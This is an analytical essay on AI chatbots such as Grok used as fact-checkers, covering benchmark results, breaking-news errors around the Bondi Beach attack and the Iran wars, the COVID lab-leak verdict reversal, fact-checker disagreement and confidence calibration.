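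The 560 mentions of Factnameh in about six weeks are a tiny share of Grok's replies, since tens of thousands of people ask it something every day. ASL19 counted only replies that named Factnameh, so the count doesn't show how often Grok used Factnameh's work without credit or contradicted it. Grok may therefore depend on Factnameh more than the count suggests, since it names a source in fewer than a third of its fact-checking answers.

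### If fewer people check claims

Professional fact-checkers can't come close to meeting the demand for verdicts. The 32 organisations covered by EDMO's *The War in Ukraine and Immigration* (2026) published 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026, or about 45 a day across the EU and Norway. Wack and Warren's sample implies that Grok received about 8,000 questions a day, counting only those that contained one of a few stock phrases. Many of those questions concerned the same posts, but AI verifiers clearly have to answer many questions without a matching fact-check.

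AI chatbots can often check claims without relying on professional fact-checkers. About half of the posts that people ask Grok about appear to be true, and fact-checkers publish few verdicts on true claims. For these, a chatbot can often use news reports, official statistics or other original documents. If professional fact-checking shrank, I would expect AI verdicts on true claims to worsen relatively little.

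Old hoaxes would also remain covered for some time. Meta used 120,000 articles in late 2025. At June's rate, the 32 organisations would need more than seven years to write that many, so many of them were probably old or came from elsewhere.

Fact-checking would suffer most for new claims that require someone to phone a witness, obtain an unpublished document or identify a building in a video. The loss would probably be worst in languages with only one or two fact-checking organisations, where a single closure could remove most of the local evidence.

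Fact-checking already shows some signs of decline. Meta reported that in the second half of 2024 it used more than 150,000 fact-checking articles to label over 27 million pieces of Facebook content in the EU. Both figures were lower a year later, although Meta may have changed how it counts. Google also stopped funding Australia's AAP FactCheck, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2025).

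AI could add to this pressure by answering readers who would otherwise have visited a fact-checker's site. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect pages for AI systems, and 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Blocking these programs may protect a site's traffic, but it can leave a chatbot with worse evidence. ASL19 advises fact-checkers to make their work easier for AI systems to find, which would help the public but wouldn't fund further investigations.

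### What fact-checkers want from AI

Lasha Kavtaradze and Bente Kalsnes found that companies promote AI as the "holy grail" of fact-checking, according to Kristiania's *Can we leave fact checking to AI?*. In *Challenges of Automating Fact-Checking* (2024), Kavtaradze examined the difficulties of a start-up that was trying to automate the work, and concluded that fully automated tools had not yet materialised.

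Grok publishes verdicts with no human review, but fact-checkers still don't want AI to publish verdicts on its own. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking* describes a study of interviews and of guidelines from 18 fact-checking organisations. In both, AI was treated as a supporting tool and people were held responsible for the content.

Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who already used AI to transcribe, summarise, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. Many thought it could also help draft Community Notes. They worried about invented sources, bias and mistakes stated confidently. One said that platforms' AI systems "only get programmed sort of in one part of the world" and so misread questions from elsewhere.

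These interviews took place between May and September 2025, before AI wrote most of the notes on X, so the fact-checkers were judging the idea of AI note writers. Fact-checkers also have an interest in arguing that their work is necessary. Even so, their concern about local context fits the Factnameh case, where Grok relied on people who knew the country and the language.

Many of them wanted volunteers to handle simple claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, and professionals to investigate complex or dangerous ones. Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a system based on this idea, in which AI first sorts the claims and decides who should review them. Volunteers could pass difficult claims on to professionals. But if the AI wrongly classed a dangerous claim as simple, a professional fact-checker would see it only if a volunteer noticed the mistake.

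## Verdicts on breaking news

Breaking news leaves professionals and volunteers little time to review a claim. Clips and rumours appear online within minutes of an attack or a missile strike. Invented stories can spread first because their creators have nothing to confirm, while reporters may need hours to reach witnesses and the police. For a while, a search may return several pages with a false answer and none with the right one. Morgan Wack, who co-wrote the study of Grok's answers in early 2026, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

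In the Eastmere example, the search ranked the right document too low. In the first hours after an attack, the right document may not have been written yet, in which case a better search wouldn't help. The verifier can still correctly label the claim unconfirmed, but it has to detect when that is the case.

### When to answer and when to wait

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and declining to answer scores 0. If the verifier has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

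*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 4 and the verifier should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. If right and wrong answers matter equally, the threshold is 50%.

A verifier that always answers will answer even below this threshold. Suppose 100 people ask about an attack in the first hour, when the verifier has a 60% chance of being right, and another 100 ask the next day, when the chance is 95%. With *c* = 4, answering everyone scores 60 − 160 = −100 in the first hour and 95 − 20 = 75 the next day. The total is −25, even though the verifier was right 77.5% of the time. A verifier that declined to answer in the first hour but answered everyone the next day would score 75.

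The rule only works if the verifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A system that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time would pass the 80% threshold and still lose an average of one point per answer.

Declining can also do harm. In the 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5, people believed false headlines more after an unsure verdict, and a verifier that declines leaves genuine footage unconfirmed. If declining loses *a* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*), which is 70% when *c* = 4 and *a* = 0.5. The harm probably depends on the wording, since "no news organisation has named the man yet" is more useful than "I can't verify this".

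### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots. Its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes 30 prompts based on ten false claims. Some imitate an ordinary person looking for news, and others someone trying to spread the falsehood.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots it tested declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to live web search. Chatbots that had once declined to answer, citing the date their training data ended, now answered from whatever they found online.

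| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Score per 100 prompts if *c* = 1 | 33 | 30 |
| Score per 100 prompts if *c* = 4 | −21 | −75 |

Correct debunks rose too, by 14 points, so people got more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A broader failure rate in NewsGuard (2025), which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Under the scoring rule, the 2025 chatbots did better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one. For claims about wars and attacks, the harm is probably greater than that.

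However, two single months are weak evidence of a trend, because the claims change each time. NewsGuard (2025) reported a broader failure rate of 40% in June 2025, and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 25% in July. The August results ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025). Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% represents three answers. NewsGuard also sells testing and data to AI companies, so it benefits when its audits find problems.

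More recent results are somewhat better. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The questions included neutral and leading ones but no malicious requests, and the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They also left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. People who switch from chatbots to a search engine may therefore be no better informed.

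### Bondi Beach, hour by hour

On Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. The Daily, a website that resembled a real Australian news site, instead credited a 43-year-old IT professional named Edward Crabtree.

The article contained obvious errors. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) noted that the article dated the attack to Saturday afternoon, more than a day too early. Its supposed reporter's byline photograph changed every time the page reloaded, according to EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*. Someone had registered the web address on the day of the attack.

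The timeline below also draws on Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*.

| Sydney time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 6:40 p.m. | The attack begins | Atkinson, citing police |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Al-Ahmed disarms a gunman | Indicator |
| About 7:45 p.m. | Footage of this circulates on X | Indicator |
| By about 11 p.m. | The television network 7News has named al-Ahmed, and experts have exposed the fake site | Indicator |
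| Early Monday | Grok first names Crabtree | Information Age |
| Monday | The Australian news agency AAP publishes a fact-check rating the Crabtree claim false | Atkinson |

If these times are right, Grok made its best-known mistake after the correct name was available. It first answered correctly, but after a user pasted in the text of the fake article, it repeated the article's story, including a visit from the prime minister. Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* reports that when another user supplied the right name, Grok still gave the name as Crabtree. Waiting for better evidence would not have prevented this error, because Grok already had better evidence when it changed its answer.

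Grok gradually gave the right name more often after users repeatedly corrected it, though it still sometimes named Crabtree. When Information Age asked, Grok named al-Ahmed and explained where the false story had come from. Its answers still depended on when and how people asked.

Grok also misidentified genuine footage and photographs. It described the video of al-Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, adding that "authenticity is uncertain". The caveat did little to offset the false description. AFP reported that Grok mistook a picture of al-Ahmed for one of an Israeli hostage, citing CNN, and footage of the attack for footage of a cyclone. It corrected the cyclone answer only after a user pressed it.

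Some of Grok's answers look more like malfunctions than misjudgements because they address a different question from the one asked, and a rule about confidence would not fix them. According to The Journal, it responded to a question about whether the hero's name was Ahmed or Crabtree by discussing gunshot wounds to Palestinian civilians. When asked about bonds issued by the technology company Oracle, it listed the casualties at Bondi.

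One of Grok's errors spread beyond the original conversation. Grok called a real photograph of a wounded survivor "staged" or "fake", and users shared the reply to support a claim that he was an actor. AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes a later article that cited Grok as evidence against the photograph. Even if Grok had corrected itself in the conversation, that article's readers might never have seen the correction.

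Community Notes contributors responded quickly. Indicator found 358 notes about al-Ahmed's identity written between 14 and 16 December, and more than 11% of all notes written on the day of the attack were about him. Conditions were unusually good, because reputable sources settled the matter within hours and the story drew raters from around the world. Even so, only about one in ten notes usually reaches the public. At that rate, about 35 of the 358 would have been shown, though the attention may have raised that number. Meanwhile, more than 2,000 accounts reposted one of the false posts on X, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*.

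### The Boston protest video

In October 2025, an AI note writer's error spread while the note was still a draft. MSNBC had posted video of large crowds at that month's "No Kings" protest in Boston against President Trump. CJR reports that the AI drafted a note claiming the video was from 2017.

Raters never approved the note, but programme contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of it began to circulate. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was recent. The AI note writer eventually acknowledged the mistake, with a screenshot of its draft.

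X had withheld the verdict, as the rule recommends when confidence is low, but people who wanted to believe the claim could still treat the draft note as a finished fact-check. X can't stop people from photographing their screens, so the AI could have avoided this only by waiting to write it.

### Grok during the wars with Iran

The best evidence on how Grok handles a developing war comes from June 2025, when Israel and Iran exchanged strikes. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok wrote from 12 to 15 June in English, Arabic and Spanish. GPT-4.1 classified nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those concerned misinformation or verification. The large sample shows how heavily people relied on Grok, but DFRLab examined particular cases closely and didn't grade all 130,000 posts.

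Users tagged Grok 353 times about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, and Grok answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok wrongly confirmed in 31% of its answers that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and in another 3% that it showed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

If a system wrongly endorses the same video in 34% of its answers, at most 66% of its answers can be right, which is below the 80% threshold. X could have detected this problem without knowing which replies were right, by checking whether Grok's replies to the same post contradicted each other. It could then have withheld a verdict when they did.

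Grok could not reliably produce a correction by itself, but the Community Note, which people had written and rated, helped a great deal. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing the note a minute later. Grok went on to cite it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still occasionally called the footage real.

Accurate news coverage could also mislead Grok. It judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Real strikes were under way, which made the clip plausible but did not authenticate it. Arab News reported that Grok and Perplexity's account on X both confirmed a false claim that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran.

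Grok did decline to judge in at least one case. A post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In the more than 170 answers DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Declining may be easier when a search finds nothing to support a written claim than when a video contains plenty of detail to describe.

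Grok made similar mistakes when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* reports that Grok misidentified footage of the bombed girls' school in Minab as a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and told users that photographs of the victims' graves came from Jakarta. These errors cast doubt on evidence of real deaths. Grok also passed on Factnameh's correct finding about Minab to people who asked, as the previous section described.

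The language of the question sometimes changed the answer. When users asked in English about an AI-generated video of missiles, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Factnameh that Grok partly guesses what an image shows from the words in the question. He advised asking what a picture shows or what text it contains, rather than "Is this real?"

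Factnameh's review contains only examples, so it can't show how often Grok was wrong. In an April 2026 NewsGuard test, a different chatbot, Mistral's Le Chat, repeated false claims about the Iran war in 50% of its English answers and 56.6% of its French ones, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. The prompts included leading questions and malicious requests, so an ordinary user would probably see a lower rate.

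### The Stanford test of same-day news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected articles from six regional BBC News services and used software to turn them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Each question was about a specific fact, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The researchers put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on, usually within a day of the article's publication.

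Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. With search switched off, the chatbots correctly answered only 51 to 61% of the questions about the United States and Canada. Live search is therefore very valuable for recent news, though it also exposes chatbots to fresh falsehoods.

Multiple-choice questions make the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the chatbots questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

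The chatbots averaged between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the six languages but only 79.3% in Hindi. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who were Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language page with a figure of 10 to 12% and answered 10%.

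Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, but some of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, and the Hindi articles covered more local news. They also treated the BBC article as correct when scoring, so an answer based on another reputable source could count as an error.

The researchers used AI models to classify 1,497 errors. The chatbot had failed to find relevant material in 38.8% of them, found a related source with different details in 32.7%, and misread the right source in only 3.3%. A more capable model might write better queries, but it couldn't retrieve a report that nobody had published.

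### Questions that contain a mistake

Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in questions about North American news so that each question assumed something false. One question, for example, attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the article had credited to a different organisation. They put 100 of these questions to each of four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Gave the correct final answer |
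|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The four had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions from the same region. GPT-5's 19% is barely better than guessing among the six options.

This largely tested whether the chatbots would decline to answer. The altered questions added the option "insufficient information to answer", which was the only sound choice in the published examples. Claude often noticed the problem but still picked another option. In a real conversation, it might have warned the user, whereas a chatbot that accepts the false detail gives no warning.

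The questions were designed to trip up chatbots, so the results don't show how often chatbots give wrong answers in everyday use. But asking why Edward Crabtree tackled the gunman involves the same kind of mistake, and breaking news produces many such questions.

### Why the good and bad results can both be right

Every question in the main Stanford test was designed to have an answer in a published BBC article, but many questions have no published answer in the first hours after an attack. NewsGuard makes its tests harder in a different way, by choosing false claims that are already spreading.

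A chatbot's accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of questions people ask. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot is right 95% of the time when a reliable report exists and 50% of the time when none does. If 2% of questions on an ordinary day concern events that nobody has reported reliably, its overall accuracy is about 94%. If that share rises to 80% just after an attack, the same chatbot's accuracy falls to 59%.

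The Stanford questions were also text, while most of Grok's reported mistakes in the two wars involved images and video. The researchers tested Grok 4 through its developer interface, and that version has agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot that replies on X.

News coverage overrepresents Grok's failures because journalists rarely report its correct answers. The coverage of Bondi therefore shows that Grok made serious mistakes, but not how often. DFRLab did measure a rate, 31%, but only for one particularly confusing video and an older version of Grok.

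People have good reason to trust a chatbot that is right about 95% of the time on ordinary news. The problem is that they may then trust it just as much in the first hour after an attack.

### Answers before and after a fact-check

Full Fact has tested what happens to chatbots' answers once a reliable report appears. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Full Fact reported the first five months of results in August.

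The charity Full Fact listed 39 major errors, some involving several chatbots. Thirty-three came before publication and six afterwards. Twenty-seven of the first 33 involved images or video, including a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane that Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all called real. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

Full Fact's articles often seem to have led chatbots to correct their errors. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after Full Fact's article appeared. Grok also corrected itself about an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances, and it cited Full Fact's work. Other outlets may have published corrections at the same time, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims without an article. But the citations make it likely that its articles helped.

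Some errors remained. Two Gemini models still labeled an AI-generated picture of Earth as real, although another Gemini model and Grok had switched to the right answer. Grok also stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then produced the false claim that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the images. A chatbot may not be able to open such a link, which could explain many of the mistakes. But people often share links, and a chatbot that can't see a picture should say so. In Full Fact's test, ChatGPT matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to a named street in Tel Aviv and gave it a precise date.

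## Contested claims and claims whose status changes

In Full Fact's test, chatbots often corrected their answers once a fact-check appeared. That only helps if the fact-check is right. Some claims have no agreed answer, and fact-checkers sometimes withdraw a verdict months later because the experts they relied on no longer agree.

### Claims that don't fit true or false

Suppose someone in Eastmere claims that closing library branches lowers children's reading scores. One good study supports this and another finds no effect. Informed people disagree, so a useful fact-check would describe the disagreement and which side has more support.

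In other cases the evidence is incomplete. Nobody has identified the first person to catch COVID-19 (Axios, *We'll probably never know how COVID originated*, 2026), so nobody can check a claim about how that person was infected. A verifier should say what evidence is missing, because counting expert opinions wouldn't replace it.

Ambiguous wording causes a different problem. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for news reporting by AI, includes the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. "Most states" could mean more than half of all governments or most of those that have spoken on the subject. A verifier could give a separate verdict on each reading.

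The last case is a dispute about values. "Eastmere cut its libraries too deeply" rests on a fact, the fall from £5 million to £3 million, but no document can show that this was too much. A verifier can confirm the figures and leave the judgement to the reader.

The four labels of the AVeriTeC benchmark cover only some of these problems. "Not enough evidence" suits the missing first patient. But AVeriTeC puts conflicting evidence and cherry-picking under one label, so an honest dispute between researchers gets the same label as a politician's selective statistic. Ambiguous claims and value judgements have no label of their own. More labels would help a little, but one claim can have several of these problems at once, as in the argument over the origin of COVID-19.

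### Facebook and the laboratory-origin claim

People used "lab leak" for at least three different claims about the COVID-19 virus: that scientists had engineered it, that it was a natural virus that had accidentally escaped from a laboratory, and that China had deliberately released it as a weapon. Columbia Journalism Review recounts how Donald Trump and others conflated the claim of an accident with the claim of a weapon, and how many journalists then dismissed both.

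In February 2020 *The Washington Post* said in a headline that Senator Tom Cotton was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had "already debunked". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist quoted in the article, later told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the *Post* had left out his statements supporting the laboratory hypothesis.

That September, the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus was man-made. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) gave the claim PolitiFact's lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", arguing that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation. He noted that an accident with a virus under study remained possible. Facebook labelled the interview as false information.

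On 8 February 2021 Facebook went further and began removing posts. Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*, a company announcement with later additions, listed the banned claims, including that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured". Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, and warned that it might remove accounts that repeatedly shared such claims. The same day, PolitiFact published Kim (2021), *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 ‘creation’*, which described an overwhelming consensus that the virus had evolved naturally.

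The removal rule lasted 107 days. In that time, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a WHO-China investigation had not given the two hypotheses balanced consideration. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a US intelligence document claiming that three researchers at the Wuhan laboratory had gone to hospital in November 2019. *Columbia Journalism Review* noted that there was still no direct evidence of a leak.

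PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on Yan from its database on 17 May and now called her claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". It kept the original article online below an editor's note. Kim's article also stayed online with a similar note. Facebook dropped its rule on 26 May, as President Biden ordered an intelligence review, according to Fortune (2021). The *Post* also corrected its article on Cotton, removing the words "debunked" and "conspiracy theory", according to The Hill's *Washington Post issues correction on 2020 report on Tom Cotton, lab-leak theory*.

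The *Post* explained that nobody had determined the origin of the virus "then as now". By its own account, its verdict was already too confident when the newspaper published it, not just in light of later events.

### Where the assessments stand in 2026

The corrections didn't establish that the virus came from a laboratory. In June 2025 a group of 27 experts convened by the WHO (2025) concluded that the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of work at the Wuhan laboratories, so the group left the question open. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin but that certainty isn't yet possible (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026).

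Virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided over where COVID-19 came from than the intelligence agencies are, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan. Michael Worobey, who worked on them, put the chance of this being a coincidence at 1 in 10,000. Supporters of the laboratory theory reply that the Chinese government supplied incomplete data and that nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Worobey's figure doesn't fully answer them, because it depends on the known cases being a fair sample of the early ones.

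The CIA moved towards a laboratory origin for COVID-19 in January 2025, but with "low confidence" and no new evidence, according to Spectrum News 13 (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the FBI and the Department of Energy already leaned that way, the department also with low confidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a partly blacked-out memo from January 2025 that the group sued the government to obtain. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports that the agencies remained divided when the US intelligence director released further files in June 2026.

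A verifier that simply trusts official websites could reach almost any verdict. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of COVID-19. *Press Releases 2026* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calls research at the Wuhan institute "widely viewed" as the source of the leak, although the intelligence agencies that the office oversees disagree. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, now thinks a leak is more likely than not, but Axios expects that the question may never have a definitive answer.

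### What a faster verifier would have changed

Facebook could already spread fact-checkers' verdicts widely in 2020. Rosen reported that in April of that year it labelled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 labels per article. Today's chatbots would also have answered individual users' questions within a minute.

Suppose a chatbot had received 10,000 questions a day about whether the virus was man-made, and had followed PolitiFact's verdict on Yan from its publication to its withdrawal 243 days later. It would have told people about 2.4 million times that the claim was false beyond doubt, with working links to reputable sources. Greater speed would not have prevented this, because the sources themselves were overconfident.

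After the withdrawal, a chatbot with live search could have helped by changing its answer within minutes, much as Grok did when a Community Note appeared on the fake airport video. But only people who asked again would have seen the new answer.

A good chatbot might also have done better than Facebook's rule from the start. It could have explained to each user that evidence against the virus being engineered did little to rule out an accidental leak, a distinction Funke's article had already made. Users could have argued with the chatbot or asked it for the opposing evidence, whereas Facebook simply removed the posts. But a chatbot might not have drawn the distinction, since much of the press had failed to.

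### How often professional fact-checkers disagree

Fact-checkers usually reach the same verdict on the same claim, but the raw figures make disagreement look common. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them (69.6%).

The researchers then read the other 228 pairs. In 98, the two organisations' rating scales differed. In 59, the fact-checkers had focused on different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. Nearly all of the remaining 14 differed because the organisations had checked the claim at different times, and only one was a real contradiction.

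Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise, and both found that salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Software that compares only the labels will record a disagreement, even though the two organisations agree on the facts.

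*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarises two smaller comparisons that found similar raw rates of agreement. Lim found that PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on 49 of 77 claims (64%), and Lelo found agreement on 97 of 142 fact-checks from the 2022 Brazilian election (68%). According to Lee and colleagues, the fact-checkers Lim studied agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on claims in between. They also cite Marietta and colleagues, who found that American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but did not agree about the consequences of the national debt.

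The fact-checkers hired to test Grok agreed only 59.3% of the time, and differences in rating scales can't explain this because they rated the same posts with the same three labels. Fact-checking organisations also choose what they publish, and may avoid claims they can't settle. Only about 6.5% of the claims checked by Snopes or PolitiFact had a match at the other organisation. The single contradiction among 749 matched pairs is therefore good evidence that fact-checkers are consistent on the claims they choose, but weaker evidence that they would be consistent on the posts people send to a chatbot.

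Experts also disagreed quite often in *NewsBench*, where they had to label claims true or false. Their agreement on the test set was 0.39 on a scale called Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If experts label 75% of claims true, for example, two experts labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of claims. An alpha of 0.39 would then mean that the experts actually disagreed on about 23%.

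### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Most benchmarks turn such disagreements into a single correct answer. In *NewsBench*, senior experts decide the final label. Other datasets take a majority vote, which Altuncu and colleagues criticise for treating every fact-checker as equally careful and unbiased.

The FACTors dataset keeps each organisation's verdict on a claim separate. It contains 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations, including 7,327 that cover 2,977 claims checked by more than one organisation. Researchers can therefore train or test a model on all the verdicts a claim received.

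Some of the disagreements in FACTors are probably not real. Software matched the claims, and the researchers didn't check the full set by hand. They set the software's threshold so that about 95% of the matches in a sample were correct. A model with 84.9% accuracy also converted many of the original verdicts to a common scale. The dataset keeps the original wording, so anyone studying a particular dispute can check it.

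Altuncu and colleagues suggest giving more credible organisations more weight in a vote. In their trial formula, longer articles and more frequent publication count as signs of credibility, though they present it only as a demonstration. Even with better weights, a vote would reduce a dispute to one answer, and for contested claims the distribution of verdicts is more informative than the winning verdict.

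### Language models and conflicting evidence

The very low scores on conflicting evidence in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest came from small models, so we can infer little from them about the chatbots of late 2026.

*NewsBench* offers newer and more encouraging evidence on ambiguous claims. AI judges agreed moderately well with the experts' labels (macro F1 of 0.69). A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

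The experts had read some claims too generously, and the AI was right to reject them. But the review covered only claims that the experts had accepted and the AI had rejected, so it can't show how often the reverse happened. The only labels allowed were true and false, so neither the experts nor the AI could express doubt.

A verifier that expresses doubt is useful only if its doubts are in the right places. Researchers call a system *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, they group answers by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

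error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and confidence)

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its calibration error, weighted by the share of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, and all of it comes from the answers given with 95% confidence.

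Perfect calibration isn't enough, however. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time could state 70% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, but those ratings wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Another chatbot with the same overall accuracy might state 95% confidence in half its answers and 45% in the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. It would also have no calibration error, but would be far more useful.

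The Brier score captures this difference. It averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. The first chatbot scores 0.21 and the second about 0.15.

*MetaFaith* (2025) separates this kind of calibration from a second kind, which is whether a model's words match its internal uncertainty. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty by generating many answers to the same question. If the answers contradict each other but the model writes "this is certainly false", the contradictions are evidence of uncertainty that its wording doesn't convey. Grok's contradictory answers about the airport video were a sign of such uncertainty.

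Calibration is especially hard to test on contested claims because the test requires knowing the right answer. Researchers can check a chatbot's confidence on old claims that later evidence settled, but nobody can yet score an estimate that COVID-19 is 30% likely to have come from a laboratory. A chatbot that is well calibrated on football results and election dates may still be badly overconfident about virology.

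### What a revisable verdict needs

A verdict on an unsettled claim should be easy to change. It needs a date and a list of the evidence behind it, so that readers can tell what it leaves out. It also needs a confidence level, a statement of what would prompt a review, and a way to notify earlier readers if the verdict changes.

The Eastmere verdict could have read "False, based on a newspaper article from January; check again after the council meets in March." Readers would then have known that 25% was only a plan. In February 2021, Facebook could have scheduled a similar review for when the joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts published its report on its January and February visit to China. The report came out in March, two months before the reversal.

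PolitiFact's withdrawn verdict on Yan had several of these features. It gave a date and a long list of sources, and the later note explained what had changed. But the rating showed how false PolitiFact judged the claim to be, not how sure it was, and an editor's note reaches only people who return to the page. In research described in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, Brautović and colleagues found that how European fact-checkers publish corrections depends more on each organisation's culture than on shared rules, and that standard-setting bodies don't systematically supervise it.

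From December 2020, Facebook notified users who had liked, commented on or reacted to COVID-19 posts that it later removed as false. But when it dropped its rule against claims that COVID-19 was man-made, it did not say in its announcement that it would notify the people whose posts it had taken down.

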